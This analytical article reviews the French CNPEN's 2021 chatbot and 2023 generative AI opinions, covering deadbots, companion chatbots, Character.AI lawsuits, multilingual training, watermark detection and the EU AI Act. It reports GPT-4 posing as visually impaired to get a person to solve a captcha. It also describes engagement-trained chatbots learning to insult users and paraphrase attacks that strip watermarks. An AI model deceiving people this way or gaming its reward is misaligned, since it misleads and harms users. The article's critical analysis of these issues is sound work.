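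Recommendation 9 concerns chatbots that use body measurements, for example from a smartwatch. A chatbot that comments on the user's heart rate can make them more engaged, but also anxious or dependent. The committee expected the effect to be greater for more vulnerable people. It asked designers to study the risk of dependence and public authorities to supervise these systems.

### Emotion and engagement in the design principles

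Half of the ten design principles are about making chatbots easier to understand or check. Developers should make sure a chatbot states its purpose, help users understand its behaviour, and tell them what data it collects and whether it profiles them. They should also explain the limits of any simulated emotion, keep parts of conversations as evidence, and open the system's architecture, data and dialogue strategies to audit if needed. Other principles cover looking for ethical problems during design and testing the solutions in realistic use, reducing language bias, and adapting chatbots to local cultural codes. The committee also wanted new rules for conversation data, modelled on those for health data.

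Principle 8, on emotion, is more demanding because it could lead a developer to leave out a feature. It deals with affective computing, the use of software to detect users' emotions, choose replies based on them, and simulate emotions. Software that labels a user as sad is making a statistical estimate from data about many other people. The CNPEN asked developers to use these techniques only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires. A chatbot that sells train tickets, for instance, has little need to simulate sadness. The principle is harder to apply to mental health, since the committee thought a "sad" chatbot might worsen one person's depression and relieve another's pain.

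The committee noted that developers often judge a chatbot by engagement, meaning the user's willingness to continue the conversation. Some use this measure in reinforcement learning, in which software tries out replies and adjusts towards those that bring the highest total reward. If each further message from the user counts as one point, the training favours anything that keeps the user typing. The committee warned that a chatbot trained in this way could start insulting users, because people tend to respond to insults.

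The warning was perceptive, but none of the ten design principles mentions engagement. An auditor who examined the dialogue strategies might discover what the developer had rewarded, and the general duty to look for ethical problems would cover the choice of reward. Otherwise the committee left the matter to researchers and encouraged them to develop new tests for chatbots in different uses. It could have asked developers to publish their measures of success, or to avoid rewarding chatbots for longer conversations with children.

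### Deadbots

A deadbot is a chatbot that imitates the speech of a dead person. The best-known case in the opinion is a young Canadian man who used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. He was struck that the chatbot "seemed to perceive emotions" and produced the right sentence at the right time. He knew it was a machine, so the case fits the committee's view that telling people they are talking to a machine does not stop them from projecting human traits onto it.

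A deadbot produces new sentences, while photographs and recordings only preserve what a person did or said. The CNPEN reasoned that these new sentences are, at best, things the person could have said. If one is offensive or out of character, the mourner may wonder whether it was a mistake or meant something, which the committee thought could be painful.

The case also shows how difficult it is to divide responsibility. OpenAI had trained the language model, Jason Rohrer, an independent programmer in California, had built and released the chatbot service, and the user had supplied his girlfriend's words. Under the committee's definitions, Rohrer was both developer and manufacturer, OpenAI was the trainer, and the user had done a little of the trainer's work. If a sentence invented by the chatbot had harmed the user, Rohrer would have carried some of the responsibility, but the opinion does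 not settle how much would have fallen on OpenAI. One reason to give OpenAI a share is that it could stop a use it disliked, since it later restricted Rohrer's access to GPT-3.

Consent is also difficult, because someone who agrees before death to the use of their messages cannot change their mind after seeing the result. If they left no instructions, their heirs might decide, but the committee saw a legal problem with this because personal data cannot be inherited like property. Without a specific law, the decision falls to the person who wants to use the deadbot, who is also the most likely to be hurt by it.

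In Recommendation 11, the committee asked the legislature to regulate deadbots, not ban them, but only after a wide public debate. In Recommendation 12, it told developers to respect the dignity of the dead and protect users' mental health, and it listed the subjects that need rules: consent, data, vocabulary, the chatbot's name, how long it may operate and the conditions of use. It didn't propose specific limits, but a Japanese project it described gives an idea of what they might look like. In 2018 a company offered bereaved families a robot with a mask of the dead person's face. The robot used only words that the person had spoken and ran for 49 days, the traditional mourning period.

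It was unclear whether deadbots help people mourn, and the committee cited news reports rather than studies of mourners. Developers say deadbots do help. The magazine Polytechnique Insights, which discusses the 2021 opinion, says it is far from certain that they only benefit users.

### Emotional reliance and Character.AI

The committee also foresaw that people could become dependent on chatbots that imitate living friends or partners. It described Azuma Hikari, a hologram "virtual girlfriend" sold by the Japanese company Gatebox, and warned that constant conversation with a virtual friend could make children in particular dependent. Yet it proposed little in response, since its recommendation on dependence covers only chatbots with access to body data and its recommendation on children covers only toys. For companion chatbots that only exchange text, it mainly asked for research into long-term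 effects.

COMETS took up the subject in 2024 and endorsed the CNPEN's recommendations. Two of the five people in its working group, Raja Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, had been members of the CNPEN, so its endorsement was not independent. COMETS thought that companion chatbots might relieve loneliness or help shy people practise speaking. It also feared emotional dependence, especially because these chatbots are always available and tend to agree with the user. Its evidence included press reports of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after conversations with a chatbot, and of a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, allegedly with the encouragement of his Replika companion. These cases are reason to study the danger, but they can't establish how common it is or whether the men would have acted differently without the chatbots. COMETS acknowledged that it was too early for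 clear, scientifically validated conclusions, and called for large, long-term studies under realistic conditions.

The question soon reached the courts in lawsuits against Character.AI, an American service on which users create and talk to AI characters. Several families claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also attributes the bankruptcy to the company's trouble earning revenue.

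Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their notice, in which they accuse the company of marketing the service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Their concerns included chatbots posing as doctors, the confusion that Recommendation 8 was meant to prevent.

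These are allegations, and the bankruptcy is not evidence of what caused a death. But the case shows the limits of disclosure as a remedy. Character.AI openly offered AI characters, so most users would have learned nothing new from a notice that the characters were machines. Restrictions on personification, or on training for engagement, would have affected the product itself. The bankruptcy also shows a practical weakness in making manufacturers responsible, because a company without money may be unable to compensate anyone. According to CBS News, the company said when it filed that it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to its intellectual property.

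### The trouble with deciding case by case

Throughout the opinion, the CNPEN asked for decisions to be made case by case. It advised manufacturers to limit personification, keep simulated emotion proportionate to the purpose and respect vulnerable users, but it did not say whether a companion chatbot may tell a user "I missed you". A manufacturer can easily conclude that it already follows all this advice.

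The committee reasoned that values conflict in different ways depending on how a chatbot is used. Efficiency may conflict with transparency, or public safety with individual freedom, and a chatbot's humanlike manner may mislead a customer but help a patient. A detailed rule written for one situation could do harm in another. The technology was also changing fast, so a ban on a particular technique might soon be out of date.

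This is a good argument against uniform rules for every chatbot, but not against firm rules for particular uses. The committee wrote a few itself, such as Recommendation 4, which says that a chatbot should not answer insults with insults or report the user to an authority. The disclosure duty in the EU AI Act likewise combines a fixed obligation with some freedom over how to meet it. Claude Kirchner, the committee's director, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that he hoped to "créer un standard" (create a standard), as Europe had done with its data protection law, the GDPR. But the GDPR is binding, and regulators can impose fines for breaking it. Under the 2021 opinion, the manufacturer would usually judge its own conduct, even when it earned more from longer conversations.

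## The 2023 opinion on generative AI

The CNPEN returned to chatbots in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought them to the general public. On 20 February, Barrot asked the committee for an opinion on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The committee adopted its opinion on 30 June, which the CNPEN called "un temps record" (record time) in its press release.

The opinion contains 22 recommendations. Ten, C1 to C10 (for *conception*, or design), are for designers and researchers, and twelve, G1 to G12, concern governance. The committee concentrated on language models and on foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that companies can adapt to many tasks. It expected major changes to jobs but left them outside the opinion's scope.

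### False answers and training data

The CNPEN reprinted a conversation with Google's LaMDA to illustrate how a language model goes wrong. A user asked when Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, and LaMDA correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever had. It did not change its answer when the user insisted. But when the user asked a few lines later what Gagarin had collected, its answer included moon rocks. The committee explained that models contain statistical links between tokens that have little to do with each other, and that they do not assess whether a statement is true. It also doubted that the warning under the ChatGPT window would help, because users tend to ignore such notices and cannot easily check an answer without sources.

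In C3, the committee asks designers to prefer good sources, chosen by explicit criteria, and to question the use of synthetic data generated by other models. Chatila (2025), in *Enjeux éthiques de l’Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique*, repeated this advice to researchers and warned that synthetic data may be a simplified and incomplete version of the original. Better data would not necessarily have prevented LaMDA's error about the moon rocks, since it had just given the right facts about Gagarin. In its 22 recommendations, the committee never asks designers to make a model cite its sources or indicate when it lacks an answer. C10 would let users lower the temperature setting to get more predictable answers, but the most probable answer can also be false.

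The committee noted that companies often have poorly paid people rate a model's answers, and it cited the TIME investigation of labellers in Kenya. Yet no recommendation deals with their pay or conditions. The Ethics and Big Data Charter's questions about contracts and wages could easily have been included in C3. Adda, who had helped write those questions, was among the contributors.

### Tests before release

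C5 and C8 are among the most concrete recommendations, because anyone can check whether a company has followed them. Under C5, designers should measure bias with standardised, freely accessible tests and publish the results on the day they release a foundation model. Under C8, they should study the model's unexpected behaviour before release, possibly with an independent "red team" that attacks the system to find faults, and publish those results too.

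Public tests can end up in a model's training data, and a good score then means little. A full account of successful attacks would help other people repeat them, and the committee did not say how much detail it wanted. The committee also made the independent team optional, so a company could test its own model and choose what to report.

The committee's example of unexpected behaviour was GPT-4, which had presented itself as a visually impaired person to get someone to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The committee called this an "illusion" of lying, in line with its view that a chatbot has no intentions. The person was still misled, which is reason enough to test for such behaviour.

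### The weight of English

Most training data are in English, which the CNPEN wrote often outweighs other languages by a factor of ten or more. The committee's example, BLOOM, was comparatively balanced, with 30% of its data in English and 12.9% in French. A public-private consortium trained the model on a French supercomputer in 2022, using 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

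Training a model on a mix of languages helps those with little written text, because the model can reuse patterns it has learned from languages with more. The committee worried that cultural assumptions might carry over in the same way, even when the model answers in another language. A model that covers hundreds of languages may also perform worse in each, although the committee cited research on ways to reduce this loss. In C9, it asked designers to respect the diversity of languages and cultures, study the influence of English, and compare multilingual models with monolingual ones.

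C9 sets no minimum share for any language, and the tests needed to measure cultural influence had yet to be developed. Training a separate model is realistic for French but hardly so for Basaa or Mboshi, languages Adda had helped record, because they have too little text.

Senator Corinne Narassiguin raised the same worry at a meeting of OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, warning that American dominance of AI would make both culture and thinking more uniform (*Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024). The office's rapporteurs recommended building databases of French-speaking cultures, a more specific remedy than C9.

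### Schools

Under G5, schools and universities should consider introducing generative AI only after studies of its effects on teaching and on learners' cognitive development. The committee reasoned that people learn by reformulating and analysing ideas, which a student skips by handing in a machine-written essay. It did not want a ban, and it asked that teachers be trained in suitable methods.

The committee observed that students were already using these systems to write dissertations, so the condition came too late for them. It could still apply to tools that schools buy. The committee also wanted public authorities to give teachers software that distinguishes students' writing from machine-generated text, but acknowledged that this would require a reliable watermark. Narassiguin told OPECST in 2024 that teachers were more worried about whether students had used ChatGPT than about how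 to work with them on using it.

### Open models and responsibility

The CNPEN was convinced that language models benefit from openness, because outside researchers can find security flaws faster and smaller companies can compete. It also took the risk of misuse seriously. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared automated disinformation, and others matched the model's performance about six months later.

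The committee's answer, G6, allows open release only if designers are aware of the risks and there are explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. Awareness is a weak condition because nobody can verify it and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The committee's comparison with dangerous biological research suggests a stricter rule, under which someone other than the designer would decide whether to release a model.

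The committee was more definite about responsibility than it had been in 2021. In G8, it places legal responsibility on the providers of foundation models and on those who deploy applications built with them, and extends moral responsibility to designers and developers. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have left all the legal responsibility for the Canadian man's deadbot to the programmer who used its model. The committee still did not say how to divide damages between providers and deployers.

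### Filters the committee wanted and feared

C2 and C7 are in tension. In C2, the CNPEN warns designers against "overpolicing" their models. It says restrictions should be proportionate to proven risks, and designers should not alter the generated language more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons" (English version). In C7, the committee asks providers for specific control and filtering mechanisms to reduce the projection of human traits.

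A filter that stops a model from writing "I feel sad" would serve C7 but spoil a short story with a first-person narrator, which C2 is meant to protect. Designers could satisfy both by filtering a chatbot's statements about itself but not its fiction, though the committee did not propose this. It also did not say what counts as a proven risk, although its evidence that projection harms users was mostly individual cases.

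### How a watermark works

The committee wanted people to be able to tell machine-made text from human writing, partly so that they could trace who was responsible for a harmful text. In C6, it asked designers of foundation models to add a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect later, and in G4 it asked for a law to make this compulsory. Alexei Grinbaum, a co-rapporteur, had co-written a paper in 2022 on the ethical need for watermarks.

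The committee also cited *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), in which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues describe a method with three steps:

1. Before the model chooses a token, a program uses the previous token and a key to split the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest. The favoured share is γ.
2. The program slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens. If only one continuation makes sense, the model will still choose it, but where several would do, it picks a favoured one more often.
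3. A detector with the same key recreates the lists and counts the favoured tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens.

A person who knows nothing of the lists will use about γ*T* favoured tokens by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half of the vocabulary is favoured and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are favoured, the score is (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would score this high roughly once in 100 million times if its tokens were independent. Repeated phrases weaken that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each one only once.

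Short texts are harder to judge. A 50-token text with the same 70% of favoured tokens scores only 2.8, which about one in 430 unmarked texts would reach by chance. A university that checked 10,000 short answers at that threshold would wrongly flag about 23 students. The committee therefore asked for watermarks only in sufficiently long and elaborate texts.

### Why robustness and interoperability conflict

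The CNPEN wanted watermarks to be robust, so that people cannot easily erase them, and interoperable, so that one program can check text from any company's model. Paraphrasing makes robustness harder to achieve. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text and the new half contains favoured tokens only at the chance rate, the count of favoured tokens falls from 140 to about 120 and z falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

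The second aim makes the first harder to achieve. A universal checker needs each model's key and its method of cutting text into tokens. Anyone who obtains the keys can edit a text until the mark disappears, or add the mark to something a person wrote and so discredit its author. Companies could keep their keys secret and each run a checking service, but then a teacher would have to consult all of them. The committee acknowledged that the balance was still to be found.

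In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained paraphrasing models to remove watermarks. These models evaded every watermarking method in the study, including ones they had not been trained on, and needed little computing power. A user who runs an open model can often just switch off the code that adds the watermark. The committee recommended both open release and compulsory watermarks but did not address the conflict between them.

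A watermark can identify much of the text that people copy unchanged from a cooperating company's chatbot. It will not identify a determined propagandist's text, and its absence is no evidence that a human wrote the text. Narassiguin similarly said at OPECST that watermarks were the beginning of an answer but difficult to apply.

### Errors in the opinion's science

Besides its mistake about token order, the committee gave the size of GPT-3.5's vectors as 512, which is the size in the basic version of the original 2017 transformer. OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-3.5, but the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-3, used vectors of 12,288 numbers. The error is awkward because the committee asks designers in C4 to study how vector size affects a model's behaviour and, through it, society.

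Both mistakes were in the web version of July 2023. They are also in the English translation, the CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which has a translator's note about the final AI Act of 2024. The claim about token order conflicts with the explanation next to it, that GPT models predict the next token from the preceding ones.

More seriously, the committee wrote that "emergent" abilities appear only in very large models, and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. That paper argues nearly the opposite, that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

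Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect answer is about p¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers therefore sees an ability appear from almost nothing, even though the share of correct tokens has grown gradually.

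C8 still applies after this correction, because a new ability may harm users whether or not it arrived suddenly. But if progress is smoother than the committee thought, designers can foresee more of it and have less excuse for being surprised.

The committee also overstated its case on privacy when it wrote that making a transformer forget something is technically impossible. A company can retrain the model without the data in question, but this is very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that remove some information, though it is hard to confirm that none of it remains.

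### The "unattainable horizon"

OpenAI and Google have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass human intelligence. The CNPEN called this "un horizon inatteignable mais toujours fascinant" (an unattainable but still fascinating horizon). The committee distrusted such talk because it feeds hopes and fears, draws attention away from concrete problems, and strengthens the companies' position in international debates about regulation.

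The committee gave no argument for the word "unattainable", which looks less justified now. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Competition problems have clear right answers, unlike much human work, so this result leaves open when AI will match people at everything, but it does not support the claim that AI never can.

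Other French experts were also sceptical. OPECST heard in November 2024 that AGI was an uncertain and distant hypothesis. A year later Chatila still listed an absence of reasoning, "malgré les apparences" (despite appearances), among the limits of generative AI, and cited tests in which models failed as problems became more complex. Those tests found real weaknesses in the models of 2024 and 2025, but they cannot support a general claim that generative AI does not reason, because models have since produced new proofs that pass computer checking.

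The committee's suspicion of the companies' motives doesn't depend on its forecast, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for its own benefit. The committee's strongest general point, which it took from the philosopher Hans Jonas, doesn't depend on the forecast either. It is that the ethical problem lies in the gap between how fast people develop technology and how fast they can foresee its consequences. That gap matters more the faster AI improves.

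### What the EU adopted

In recommendation G7, the committee asked the EU to classify generative AI systems, and foundation models on the market, as high-risk. Open models under a non-commercial licence would have been exempt from this classification but still subject to transparency and evaluation duties. Under the final AI Act, a system's risk level instead depends mainly on its use, so software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk while a poetry generator is not. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament and an OPECST rapporteur, also argued for regulating the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself.

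Separate rules for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, take measures against serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

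This is a better fit than G7, which would have put the same label on very different products. But the Act does not require companies to publish their test results alongside each model, which the committee had wanted in C5 and C8.

The Act is closest to the opinion in its rules on watermarks. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The committee had asked for two of these qualities, although nothing indicates that its opinion influenced the wording. The Act does not specify a technique.

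This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the Act, the European Commission proposed giving systems on the market before that date until 2 February 2027 to comply. The Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* on that package called for the Act to become an international standard, as the GDPR had.

The committee had also welcomed two draft directives on compensation. The Commission abandoned the one on AI liability in 2025. The other, a revised directive on defective products, explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It gives part of G8 legal force, because someone injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer.

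### INESIA and the French response

The committee also wanted France to create a sovereign centre for research and training on "AI, science and society" (G1), as well as a platform to share good and bad practices and an agency to monitor them (both G3). In January 2025, the government created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and safety. It coordinates four existing bodies, including the research institute Inria and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and is not a separate legal entity.

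INESIA provides some of the technical expertise that G3 requires, but its job is to evaluate AI, not to collect users' experiences or teach ethics. The CCNEN, the permanent ethics committee, can deliberate on the questions in G1 but is not a research and training centre. Both recommendations are therefore only partly fulfilled, and Chatila was still presenting G3 to researchers in Grenoble in November 2025.

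He also described a survey that shows why such a platform could be useful. It drew 2,534 responses from researchers at Danish universities. They approved of using AI to edit language and analyse data, disapproved of using it to design experiments and review colleagues' work, and disagreed about synthetic data. Chatila concluded that each discipline needs its own guidelines. He added to G8 that users remain responsible for what they do with the results.

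Chatila was a co-rapporteur, so he is hardly an independent judge of the opinion. French medical experts have also drawn on it, mainly for its description of the technology, which is its least reliable part. In parliament, Pradal and Rambaud (2024) dealt with many of the same issues in *Les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative*, including the marking of content and civil liability. They favoured having the CNIL, France's data protection authority, supervise generative AI. Unlike the agency in G3, the CNIL already had staff and legal powers, though the two members of parliament thought its status and resources would have to change.
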